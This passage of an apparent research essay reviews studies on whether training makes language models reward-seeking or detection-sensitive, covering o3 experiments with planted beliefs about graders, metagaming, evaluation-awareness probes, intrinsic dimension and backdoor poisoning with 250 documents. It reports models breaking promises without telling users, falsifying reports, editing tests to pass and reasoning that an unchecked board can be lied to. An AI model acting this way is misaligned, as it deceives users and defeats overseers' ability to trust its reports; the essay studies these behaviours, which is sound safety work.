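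The programming result has held up better, mainly because nobody has rerun the experiment. Wen and colleagues had found that the trained model wrote denser programs with fewer helper functions, which people struggled to check. But programs had to fit into 384 tokens, and that limit alone could have encouraged this style. About a third of the problem descriptions were also cut short. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study either, so it remains true that people accepted more wrong answers from these particular models. However, the original study no longer shows that ordinary training on human preferences has this effect.

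For the simplicity argument, the corrected run is useful evidence about g, because honest answers earned more reward when the model could find the truth and the judge could check it. But neither version measures D, and neither tests knowledge or use, because the experiment never varied what the model could learn about its observer. Most of the wrong answers in the reading task also aren't candidates for a detection-sensitive policy. To misbehave only where a rater won't notice, a model has to know when it is misbehaving, and a model that hasn't seen the passage usually can't know that its answer is wrong.

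### Prediction or habit

Two mechanisms could produce answers that exploit what people miss. A model might predict what its rater will check and adjust its answer accordingly. Or training might have strengthened habits that happen to win raters' approval, such as a confident tone or dense code, without the model predicting anything when it answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) offers the second kind of explanation for sycophancy, in which biased preference data lead to a biased reward, which then changes the model's behaviour.

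While the observer stays the same, it is hard to tell whether a model is predicting the observer's reaction or following a learned habit. Paid raters are usually anonymous to the model, as Williams and colleagues point out, so it can only learn what works on raters in general. A prediction about the average rater would favor the same behavior every time, and the model can learn that behavior as a habit without making the prediction.

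Wen and colleagues suggest that their programming model may have learned to predict the tests people write. Its faulty programs often passed all three to five of a rater's tests, none of which had appeared in training, whereas faulty programs from the original model typically failed the first test. But people mostly wrote simple tests, and the training reward was also based on simple tests. That reward correlated with human verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). Programs shaped to handle easy inputs will pass most simple tests, so the model could have passed the raters' tests without learning to predict them.

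They also tried a probe that had detected deliberately planted bad code almost perfectly in another model, but it did little better than guessing on their own trained model. We would expect this if the model had no internal sense of deceiving anyone, but it is weak evidence of that, because a probe built for one kind of deception can easily miss another.

The results from simulated users are more mixed. The favourite-colour experiment supports habit, since a learned link between red and indulgent replies is enough to explain it. The conversations with identical openings look more like prediction, because the chatbot had to infer what each user wanted. There is also some evidence that training taught more than a set of phrases, since a chatbot trained to give harmful advice about things like gambling went on to lie consistently about failed bookings, a setting it had never trained on. It may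 have learned a general rule such as "say whatever will please this user", or it may have become broadly dishonest, as can happen after training on bad medical advice.

A better test would give the model new information about its observer after training and check whether its behaviour changes immediately. The chatbot that had learned to indulge people who like red could talk to a user who likes blue but plainly wants encouragement. If it acts on a prediction of approval, it should indulge this user, while a habit tied to colour would make it give good advice. The programming model could be told in its prompt that the rater will test only very large inputs. A model that predicts the rater's approval would then take more care with large inputs and perhaps less with small ones, but a model with a fixed habit would write much the same program as before.

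Experimenters could also erase whatever represents the rater's beliefs, as with the router in the stories about Anna's cup, and see whether the misleading answers stop. Neither team ran these tests, and later work on their experiments hasn't either. For automated graders, experiments with OpenAI's o3 come closer to such a test, because they change what the model believes about the grader and measure what it does next.

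## OpenAI's o3: acting on beliefs about the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Axel Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research gave models false beliefs about what a grader rewards, then measured how much the models' behaviour changed to match.

They mainly studied o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. They used four checkpoints from a stretch of reinforcement learning meant to improve o3's abilities, before it had any safety training. The released o3 had safety training, so it may behave differently.

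### Planting a belief

If a grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a model that seeks the grader's approval behaves just like one that tries to do what the developers want. To tell the two apart, the researchers had to make a model believe that the grader and someone else wanted different things. They did this with invented documents:

1. They described a fictional world in which OpenAI's code grader gives higher scores to programs that use list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python. In the same world, users prefer ordinary loops.
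2. A language model turned each of the two preferences into about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and meeting transcripts.
3. One copy of the model under test trained on all of these documents, about 20 million tokens, by predicting the next token as in pretraining.
4. A second copy trained on documents with the preferences reversed, so that the grader likes loops and users like comprehensions.
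5. Both copies then wrote programs in response to prompts that mentioned neither preference.

If the first copy uses comprehensions much more often than the second, the model is siding with the grader. Suppose the first copy uses them at rate r<sub>1</sub> and the second at rate r<sub>2</sub>. The measure is the difference in log-odds:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{r_1}{1-r_1} - \ln\frac{r_2}{1-r_2}$$

A positive value favours the grader. Log-odds are useful because a rate that starts near 0 or 100 percent has little room to move, even if the belief has a strong effect.

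The documents describe only what each party prefers. They don't describe an AI acting on those preferences, because a model could simply imitate that AI.

Users need the opposite preference from the grader because models draw conclusions about one party from what they learn about another. In an early version of the experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents about an EU regulation requiring comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership would want to comply and started using comprehensions. Similarly, a helpful model that learns what a grader rewards might reasonably assume that users want it too.

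Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would take far less work, but a model may not believe what it reads there, because the planted beliefs are false and often implausible (in one set of documents, OpenAI's leadership insists on double quotation marks). A capable model may also recognise the conflict as a test and do what it thinks the tester wants. When Højmark and colleagues put the conflict in the user's message, the newer model GPT-5.5 sided with the grader by 19 percentage points against OpenAI's leadership and by 40 against users. After they added a one-line label hinting at a hidden purpose, it leaned slightly against the grader, by 9 and 5 points respectively.

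Instilling the belief through training seems to avoid most of this. A search of about 80,000 responses from models with planted beliefs found one suggesting that the information might be a distraction. But the search could not detect doubts that the models didn't write down.

### Models with known aims

The researchers first tested the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. For the version trained to please the grader, reversing the preferences of the grader and users changed how often it used comprehensions by 81 percentage points.

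On three other sets of coding tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to its training, since the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader and this version had learned its new aim least well. It had still moved towards users on all four sets of tasks compared with the original. The method therefore seems better at detecting a change in what a model responds to than at ranking the parties in absolute terms. The o3 results mostly concern change, so this weakness matters less for them.

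These versions had learned their aims from fairly few examples. An aim that someone has just trained into a model may be easier to detect than one that emerged during a long run of reinforcement learning.

### Fourteen sets of coding tasks

The researchers fine-tuned o3 to believe that different parties preferred or required different coding styles. The choices were comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. In some models, what the grader preferred conflicted with what users or OpenAI's leadership preferred, or with what the fictional EU law required. In others, the conflict was between two of those three parties, to test whether o3 was becoming more responsive to everyone's preferences. This took 36 fine-tuned models for each of the four checkpoints.

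The models then wrote code for 14 sets of tasks. Some were ordinary programming exercises, and ten involved a moral conflict, such as whether to disable a monitoring system. Only the style of the code counted for this measurement.

Averaged over all 14, o3's tendency to side with the grader increased from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whichever party the grader was in conflict with. The estimated probability that the increase was real rounded to 100 percent in all three cases. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so o3 was clearly not becoming equally responsive to everyone. Those gaps may still have changed somewhat, since the probability of some increase was 98 percent for users against EU law.

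The results were less consistent for individual tasks. The increase was clear on short Python tasks, but on a set of practice exercises that o3 solved as an agent, working with files over many steps, the probability of an increase was only 60 to 81 percent, depending on the grader's rival. These exercises are among the tasks closest to a coding assistant's ordinary work, so the average may overstate the change there.

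### A broken promise

A second experiment planted beliefs about honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other set, the grader rewards honesty, while leadership wants the task finished at any cost. The model then had a coding task that required a restricted editing tool. To get access to the tool, it had to promise a supervisor never to use it, so it could finish the task only by breaking the promise.

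| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewards finishing multiplied the model's odds of breaking a promise by about 68 at the later checkpoint, but only doubled them at the earlier one. Neither rate at the earlier checkpoint was near 0 or 100 percent, so the difference there could have been much larger. The pattern was similar on a task that tempted the model to falsify a regulatory report.

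In one response from the later checkpoint, the model recalled that OpenAI's leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, even if the task gets done. It then reasoned that the grader would run the program's tests. It made the promise anyway and broke it without telling the user. The researchers picked this example because it was clear, and many others are harder to follow.

The later o3 checkpoint already broke its promise about 87 percent of the time before it had read any of the documents. Believing that the grader rewards finishing barely changed that rate. Nearly all of the difference between the two beliefs came from the one that the grader rewards honesty, which made the model keep its promise. At the earlier checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its starting rate, probably because they all discuss honesty at length.

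Both copies of the later checkpoint were trained on thousands of documents in which somebody important demands honesty. The model mostly complied when the grader made the demand, but its behavior barely changed when OpenAI's leadership did.

Failure to learn from the documents is unlikely to explain the earlier checkpoint's weaker response. After training on the documents about coding style, all four checkpoints could say which style the grader preferred almost without error. They also remembered the rival's preference well, and neither kind of recall improved systematically over the run. (This check did not cover the documents about honesty.) The o3 checkpoints could therefore absorb beliefs about the grader roughly equally well, but their behaviour depended on those beliefs far more after further reinforcement learning.

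Given the reply from pretrained knowledge, we would expect this if the knowledge comes first and later training only connects it to behaviour. It also means that a test of what a model knows about its observers can miss an important change, since a quiz about the grader's preferences would have given almost the same result at every checkpoint.

### After training on tests that models could cheat

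If reinforcement learning makes models depend on the grader's preferences, training that openly rewards cheating should strengthen the effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks with automated tests that the model could edit. The model learned to change the tests instead of solving the problems. Højmark and colleagues had no part in this training, so they could use the model as an independent check on their method.

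They planted beliefs about coding style in the original model and in the cheating version. Reversing the grader's preference changed the use of comprehensions by an average of 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the cheating version. In a second open model, Kimi K2.5, the same kind of training increased the effect from 2 to 15 points. Redwood's researchers had already noticed that gpt-oss-120b learned to cheat faster and talked more openly about rewards, which fits the difference between the two models.

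The large increase in gpt-oss-120b is hard to explain as a narrow habit. There is little reason to expect a model that had learned only to edit test files to write its lists differently when it believed the grader liked comprehensions, and the invented documents never mentioned editing tests. Training on one way to please a grader seems to have made the model more likely to try to please graders in general.

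Some of what the model learned was still habit. In one follow-up, the researchers asked the cheating version a plain question about which coding style a party preferred. In 23 of 96 responses, it gave no usable answer and instead tried to search for one in places such as a nonexistent code repository. Searching may have helped in training, but it was useless in a conversation with no files. The same model can evidently have both flexible knowledge of what a grader wants and habits it applies where they don't help.

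### Other explanations for the rise

Højmark and colleagues checked several other explanations for the trend in o3. The trend also appeared among responses of similar length, so it was not just a result of later checkpoints reasoning for longer and having more chances to remember the documents. It did not depend on using log-odds or removing garbled responses. They also tested whether later checkpoints found it harder to believe that users or OpenAI's leadership care about quotation marks. The latest checkpoint rated the documents slightly less realistic than the earliest did, by less than one point on a 20-point scale, and the drop was similar for every party.

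The researchers could not rule out every alternative explanation. A model that becomes a better programmer might associate code more closely with graders than with users, whatever its goals. The researchers suggest comparing the grader with Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely tied to code, but they have not run this comparison. Fine-tuning on the documents might also have changed the models in other ways. All the evidence for a rise during ordinary reinforcement learning comes from a single run of one model, and nearly all of it from short tasks.

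Their experiments with prompts raise another possibility. When the user's message stated the conflict outright, the earliest checkpoint sided with the grader about as much as the latest did:

| Grader's rival | Earliest checkpoint | Latest checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Users | +56 points | +69 points |
| OpenAI's leadership | +50 points | +48 points |

When the conflict appeared in the developer's instructions instead, the earliest checkpoint followed the grader more than the latest one did. In most of these tests, the prompt also included an instruction to think about each party's preferences.

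At the earliest checkpoint, o3 may already have been willing to follow the grader if something reminded it of the grader's preference. Further training might then have increased how often o3 thinks of the grader without a reminder, rather than how much weight it gives the grader's opinion. Some direct evidence supports this. Among the longest responses to the ten tasks with a moral conflict, the share that mentioned a planted preference rose from about 1 percent at the earliest checkpoint to 11 percent at the latest. On the other tasks, nearly all such mentions were about the grader.

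Højmark and colleagues prefer a different explanation: the prompts give a misleading picture because the latest checkpoint reasons more about whether it is being tested. That checkpoint is also generally worse at following instructions, which would weaken its response to anything in a prompt. When they looked only at responses in which the model had correctly recalled a planted preference, the increase remained. This is a reasonable answer to the alternative, but it is fragile because at most 1.1 percent of the earliest checkpoint's responses passed this filter on each of the ten added tasks, and on several tasks none did.

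The two explanations differ in what training had to add. A model that already has a model of its observers must also retrieve the relevant prediction at the right moment and act on it. If the results from prompts are a fair guide, o3 could already act on such predictions early in the run, and further reinforcement learning mainly improved retrieval. If Højmark and colleagues are right, training also increased the effect of these predictions on behaviour. Under both explanations, training made o3's behaviour depend much more on its beliefs about the grader.

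### Reasoning about oversight

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that over the same run, o3's written reasoning included more and more about how someone might score or monitor the model. The paper calls this "metagaming", after tabletop game players who use knowledge from outside the game to decide what their characters do, and defines it as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task.

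The share of responses in which o3 recognised that it was in an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent on alignment tests and stayed at zero on ability tests. The broader kind of reasoning about scores and monitors increased on both. Longer reasoning can't explain all of this, since the increase also occurred in the task about falsifying reports, where the reasoning stayed about the same length.

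How often o3 mentioned being evaluated depended on what it had to gain. In one task, the prompt stated that a score above a certain threshold would block o3's deployment. Remarks about being evaluated became much more common over the run in this task, but not in a version where a score *below* the threshold would block deployment. A general tendency to mention tests would probably have produced an increase in both versions.

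More reasoning of this kind did not necessarily mean worse behaviour. In a task about a survey on the model's desire for power, o3 considered more possible forms of oversight as training went on, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also found no sign of the broadly malicious character that models can adopt after training on bad medical advice, and successful cheating remained rare in the training tasks themselves. A transcript full of remarks about graders therefore gives little evidence of what the model would have done with a different belief, so an experiment that changes the belief is more informative.

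A published objection is that this reasoning isn't gaming. Prompt writers rarely specify how much the model should consider beyond the task itself. One person who sets a coding problem may want the model to ignore how the program will be scored, while another may write the same prompt and expect it to think about hidden tests, as a careful programmer would. To work out what the writer meant, the model has to consider who wrote the prompt and why, and even that could count as metagaming under the definition. On this view, many of the transcripts show the model trying to interpret ambiguous or very strange text.

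This criticism of the label is largely right. Schoen and Nitishinskaya themselves describe metagaming as broadly useful and not harmful in itself, and they concede that the reasoning is often too tangled to show why o3 did something. The objection is weaker against the experiment with the broken promise. In the clearest example, o3 was clear about what OpenAI's leadership wanted, because it had just recalled it.

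A related criticism is that people who use recent models for everyday work often see little of this behaviour. Models may pursue a grader's approval mainly in situations that resemble their scored training tasks. Højmark and colleagues would probably agree in part, since they treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed metagaming in only about 0.01 percent of a sample of real conversations from OpenAI's coding tool, though this figure excludes any metagaming the models didn't write down.

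The effects of safety training varied widely by task. In the task about falsifying reports, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. In an impossible coding task, metagaming hardly changed, from 62.1 to 58.3 percent. In the task where a high score would block deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent. Even the first result is ambiguous, because the model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons or may have stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

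### Where o3's knowledge of graders came from

If the reply from pretrained knowledge is right, most of what o3 knew about its graders came from text. Plenty has been written about exams, code review, automated tests and the training of language models, so o3 very likely finished pretraining with a general idea of a process that scores programs and can be fooled.

Although o3 wrote more about being tested as training went on, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no significant improvement in its ability to tell tests from real use when asked afterwards. They suggest that o3's inclination to think about tests changed more than its ability to recognise them. This result is the best evidence that some of the knowledge came early, meaning before the run they studied. That run was only part of o3's training, so the earlier period could include fine-tuning as well as pretraining.

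The planted beliefs are only limited evidence that the checkpoints already had a concept of a grader. All the checkpoints easily learned what the grader prefers, but they also learned what a nonexistent EU law favors. A model can also remember a fact about a grader without knowing that this grader is scoring the present task.

Other knowledge probably came from reinforcement learning. In the response with the broken promise, o3 wrote that its work is usually graded on whether its final message is correct and the tests pass. This sounds like its own training tasks, although it could also come from public writing about how companies train coding agents. On tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking, the checkpoints searched for grading scripts or similar files in roughly a quarter to a third of runs, and the latest checkpoint did so more often. During training, o3 also began to use words such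 as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be judging it. People rarely use these words that way, so o3 probably did not simply copy the usage from text.

Pretraining probably gave o3 the idea of a grader and much of what one might check, while reinforcement learning supplied details of the graders it actually faced. Nobody has measured how much came from each. A model's knowledge of automated graders may depend more on later training than its knowledge of human raters does, because far less text describes how a particular scoring program behaves than how people behave. Similarly, Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, predicted people much better than it predicted an artificial player.

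Details learned during reinforcement learning count towards the extra cost D only if an honest agent has no use for them, such as the fact that a grader never reads a certain log file. The o3 experiments don't provide a figure for D. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit, so the number of scored attempts between two checkpoints would give an upper limit on the information the scores supplied, as it did for the chatbots trained on thumbs-up ratings. Neither study reports that number. The 20 million tokens of documents can't be used instead, because they instilled the belief, and the experiment was designed to measure how that belief is linked to behaviour.

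In a more direct experiment, researchers could ask the pretrained model to predict the scores that o3's real graders gave to a set of programs, then repeat the question at each later checkpoint. Any improvement would come from knowledge added by later training. They could also plant beliefs about the grader in the pretrained model and see whether its behaviour changes. No published study appears to have done either.

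### What a grader rewards and what it can see

Adapting to a grader's preferences is different from misbehaving when unobserved. The documents changed what o3 believed the grader wanted, but they did not vary what o3 believed the grader could see. If a grader openly rewards finishing by any means, a reward-seeking model will break its promise even where that grader can see it. The supervisor in the experiment was deceived, but the supervisor's judgement did not decide the score.

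Reward-seeking is closer to the instrumental policy Christiano described, which gives whatever output it expects to score best. Whether a reward-seeking model becomes detection-sensitive therefore depends on the grader's flaws and on how accurately the model predicts them. It is also unclear what such a model does when it believes there is no grader. It might fall back on the ordinary helpful behaviour it learned elsewhere.

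Some of o3's written reasoning comes closer to the policy in the original coding example. In the survey task, o3 gave private answers about its desire for power and then had to send a copy to a safety board. In one response, it wrote that the board "can't check. So we can lie", then worried that a hidden evaluation might compare the two sets of answers. In another task, o3 was told not to use code for its calculations. It wondered whether anyone would know, concluded that they would see the code it ran, and decided to obey. In both cases o3 weighed the chance of detection before it acted, but these are selected examples, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn against treating such reasoning as the cause of what the model does.

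Planting beliefs could test this properly. Two copies of a model would learn that the grader rewards honesty. One would also learn that the grader reads the full record of every action, and the other that it reads only the final report. Both would then face the supervisor's promise, or a slow test that they could fake. If only the second copy cheated, its behaviour would depend on what it believed the grader could see, since both copies would hold the same belief about the grader's preferences. Comparing checkpoints from before and after further reinforcement learning would show whether this effect grows in the same way as the effect of beliefs about preferences did.

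## Whether the cost falls as models grow

The o3 checkpoints all came from one model at different points in its training, so comparing them can't show the effect of size. D is the difference in length between the policy that misbehaves only when unobserved and the honest policy. Larger models track beliefs better, so they should start fine-tuning with a better observer model and need less added to it. But they may also need less added to be honest, so D may not fall as models grow.

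Nobody appears to have measured D at several model sizes. The closest existing measurements are of how well probes separate tests from real use, how small an adjustment can teach a model a task, and how many examples it takes to install a conditional behaviour.

### Telling a test from real use

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) compared 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. At every layer of each model, they computed the average difference in activations between prompts that suggest a test and prompts that suggest ordinary use. They used this difference, which is a direction in the model's internal state, as a probe, measuring how far the activations pointed in that direction on 400 other prompts, some from tests and some from real users.

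Their score builds on a standard measure called AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test prompt gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen real one. A useless probe has an AUROC of 0.5. The score is the distance from 0.5 at the model's best layer:

$$\text{score} = \max_{\text{layers}} \left|\text{AUROC} - 0.5\right|$$

AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.25 both give a score of 0.25, because a probe that ranks the prompts backwards separates them just as well.

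The scores rose with size, and Chaudhary and colleagues described the trend as a power law that could forecast the awareness of future models, but the fit is loose. Noël (2026) puts the correlation between size and score at 0.60 in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, so size accounts for only about a third of the variation between models. The main analysis left out the Qwen models because the smaller ones had unusually high scores and may have seen test questions in training. For gpt-oss-20b, just changing the template that formats a conversation changed the score substantially.

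*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) applied a similar method to 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, including six sizes of Qwen2.5. Manek also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test or from real use.

| Model | AUROC at the best layer | Position of that layer (0% = start of network) | Correct when asked |
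|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.71 | 33% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.79 | 96% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.79 | 97% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.69 | 56% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.75 | 2% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.73 | 3% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.76 | 89% | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.66 | 98% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.59 | 30% | 51% |

The AUROC has no steady trend in Qwen2.5 and falls with size in Gemma 2. The probe also doesn't predict the answers well. Llama 3.2 1B had the highest AUROC of all 11 models, at 0.87, but was right only 51 percent of the time when asked and gave a usable answer to only 60 percent of the questions.

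In both families, the best layer tends to move from near the end of the network in small models to earlier in the largest ones. Manek tentatively suggests that larger models represent the distinction more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt. An explanation that fits at least as well is that a probe two percent of the way through a network may mostly be detecting individual words, because the network has hardly begun to combine information from different words by then.

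### Whether the probes read format

Both studies scored their probes on the same 400 prompts. The test prompts are multiple-choice questions, and the rest are ordinary requests. Noël found that a classifier based only on which words appear separates the two groups almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.993. A good probe score could therefore mean only that the network represents whether a prompt looks like an exam question.

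Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested this objection on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by varying format and context separately. She trained one probe on benchmark questions and ordinary requests, as in earlier work, and another on all four groups in the table below, so that format no longer predicted the correct label. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

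| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions in their usual format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines of dialogues from a benchmark | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary requests | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe was clearly detecting the format of requests rather than their style, since rewriting them in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect.

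The other probe's success is harder to interpret. It classified every opening line of a dialogue as part of a test, though nothing in those lines shows that they are. It had probably learned to recognise which collection a prompt came from, since the prompts used to check it came from the same four collections as its training data. The experiment shows that format can produce all of the usual signal in this model, but it doesn't show that there is also a more abstract signal.

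Noël tested whether wording could also produce the trend with size. The experiment paired six ways of announcing a test with six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and used each of the 36 pairs with the same tasks. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between size and score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Four models are very few for a correlation, but the sign also changed with the wording in two other model families.

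Picking the best of many layers inflates every score, but the trend reported by Chaudhary and colleagues held when Noël corrected for this, with the correlation falling only from 0.60 to 0.56. Nobody has done the most important check, which is to repeat the measurement on Chaudhary and colleagues' 15 models with other wordings. The evidence for the shift in depth looks weaker, because drawing a different sample of prompts typically moved the best layer across about a quarter of the network, and in one case across most of it.

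Some evidence suggests that size changes what models use to spot a test, even if it doesn't reliably change the score. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models to classify prompts and explain their reasoning. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90 percent of the stated reasons concerned format or artificial-looking details. In those with 12 to 14 billion, the share was about 60 percent, and most of the other reasons involved the prompt's purpose or memory of a known benchmark. A shift towards purpose would be relevant to an observer model, which has to represent why someone is asking. However, a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, and remembering a benchmark doesn't help a model predict a new reviewer.

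Whatever the probes detect, some of it is present before fine-tuning. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that probes on the base versions of two OLMo 3 models could already distinguish benchmark prompts from real conversations. Fine-tuning on example answers strengthened the signal, and later training changed it little. But across six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, the probe's output for a prompt had a correlation below 0.19 with whether the model mentioned being tested.

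None of this gives a dependable trend with size, and evaluation awareness is in any case only a small part of an observer model.

### Intrinsic dimension

The size of the adjustment that fine-tuning needs is closer to a description length. One way to measure it is the task's intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of adjustable values with which training can reach a chosen level of performance.

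Take a toy network with three weights, all equal to 1, and a task that it solves whenever the weights add up to 6. Training could adjust all three weights, but it doesn't have to. Pick a random direction, such as (0.5, −0.2, 0.9), and allow the weights to move only along it:

$$(1, 1, 1) + t\,(0.5, -0.2, 0.9)$$

The sum is now 3 + 1.2t, so t = 2.5 solves the task. Almost any other direction would have worked with a different t. One adjustable value is enough, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. If the task required each weight to have one exact value, a random line would almost certainly miss the solution, and training would need three adjustable values.

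In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) applied this idea to pretrained language models. They trained only d values and used a fixed random map to turn them into changes to all the weights. A computer can regenerate the map from a single seed, so describing the fine-tuned model takes little more than the d values and the pretrained weights. They therefore interpret d as the description length of the task given those weights, much like L in the formula for D.

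They looked for the smallest d that reached 90 percent of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning. These are their estimates for two tasks, which involve judging whether two sentences or two questions mean the same thing:

| Model | Sentences | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

The larger version always needed fewer values, by 14 to 85 percent. The same trend appeared across a wider collection of models. Intrinsic dimension also fell over the course of a single pretraining run, as measured on six tasks that pretraining never included. These models are tiny by current standards, and the tasks are simple.

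More recent work has found the same trend in models that write out their reasoning. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small adapters for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Training just 13 values (208 bits) raised the model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems from 76 to 91 percent, and training 120 values raised it to 95 percent. Larger Qwen2.5 models needed fewer values in absolute terms to come within 5 percent of full fine-tuning, and Morris and colleagues suggest that models with a trillion parameters might need only a handful for many tasks.

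The 13 values probably taught the model little mathematics. In a second set of experiments in the paper, the untrained model already scored 88.2 percent on these problems, and training 13 values raised this to 91.8 percent. Much of the larger gain in the first set may therefore have come from learning how to present an answer or how long to reason. Morris and colleagues propose that the knowledge was already in the weights and only the style had to change. This makes the result more relevant to the reply from pretrained knowledge.

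When the model learned from example solutions instead of scores, 13 values brought it to only 83 percent, and it needed adapters 100 to 1,000 times as large to match reinforcement learning. The proposed explanation is that the model also tries to learn the many irrelevant details in an example, whereas a score contains little information, all of it about success. If so, measurements based on example answers, including those from the bad medical advice, may overstate how much reinforcement learning would have to add.

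Model family and post-training matter as well as size. Llama models needed about ten times as many values as Qwen models for the same performance, possibly because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that the pretrained OLMo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on grade-school mathematics. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly helped, partly because the post-training data included such problems. Extensive training for honesty should likewise make honest behaviour very short to specify, whatever the size of the model.

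Increasing a model's size doesn't make every way of doing a task easier to learn. Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, trained Gemma 3 models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters to solve the same mathematics problems using different styles of written solution. For each style, they looked for the smallest low-rank adapter that reached the same accuracy threshold on the training problems. In the larger model, learning solutions written as short programs took about 1.5 million trained parameters, while learning very terse solutions took over 500 million.

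The larger model needed smaller adapters than the smaller model for well-structured solutions, but it could need far larger ones for poorly structured solutions, with over 500 million values compared with 31 million for the smaller model. Part of this increase may reflect a higher accuracy target, because the target depended on each model's best performance. Still, D does not necessarily fall as models grow, because greater size can widen the gap between a natural way of behaving and an awkward one.

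None of these adapters taught a model to respond to an observer, so the 208 bits are not an estimate of D. A direct test would train the smallest possible adapter for an honest policy and another for a detection-sensitive policy, at several model sizes within one family.

### A near-constant number of examples

The number of examples needed to install a conditional behaviour seems not to depend on model size. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model behave differently when a particular phrase appeared, but 100 were not.

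The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents were a much smaller fraction of their training data. Neither this nor halving or doubling the amount of ordinary text at a fixed model size made much difference.

The experiment tried only three document counts (100, 250 and 500), so the true threshold could vary by a factor of up to 2.5 between model sizes without changing these results. It probably varies less, because models of every size began to show the behaviour after seeing similar numbers of the documents during training.

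In the odds formula, two policies break even after D/g examples. A constant count as models grow therefore suggests that D/g stays roughly constant, either because neither D nor g changes or because both change in proportion. For example, a larger model might need fewer bits for the behaviour but also gain proportionally less from each example.

Applying the count to a detection-sensitive policy has two further problems. First, Souly and colleagues installed the behaviour during pretraining, whereas D measures what training adds afterwards. They found that the absolute number of examples mattered most in fine-tuning too, but didn't compare a range of model sizes there. Second, the condition was a fixed phrase, which any language model can recognise without knowing anything about people. The count is best seen as evidence about the switch alone, and it gives no reason to think the switch is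 easier to install in larger models.

### Why the difference could shrink, stay level or grow

The total length of a policy can fall while D stays the same. Suppose that a detection-sensitive policy contains the whole honest policy, plus 10,000 bits for the observer model, the misbehaviour and the switch. With invented numbers, moving to a larger model could have any of these effects:

| Model | Honest policy | Detection-sensitive policy | D |
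|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 5,000 bits | 15,000 bits | 10,000 bits |
| Larger model, every part 80% shorter | 1,000 bits | 3,000 bits | 2,000 bits |
| Larger model, only the honest part shorter | 1,000 bits | 11,000 bits | 10,000 bits |
| Larger model, honest part shorter but observer harder to predict | 1,000 bits | 14,000 bits | 13,000 bits |

We might expect the second row if the trend in intrinsic dimension applies to everything a model learns. Both policies benefit by the same percentage, so the difference between them also shrinks. This is the most likely outcome while the observer model is the largest part of D and the observer stays the same. A larger model might more accurately represent what its reviewer has seen, and in a form that a small adapter can access.

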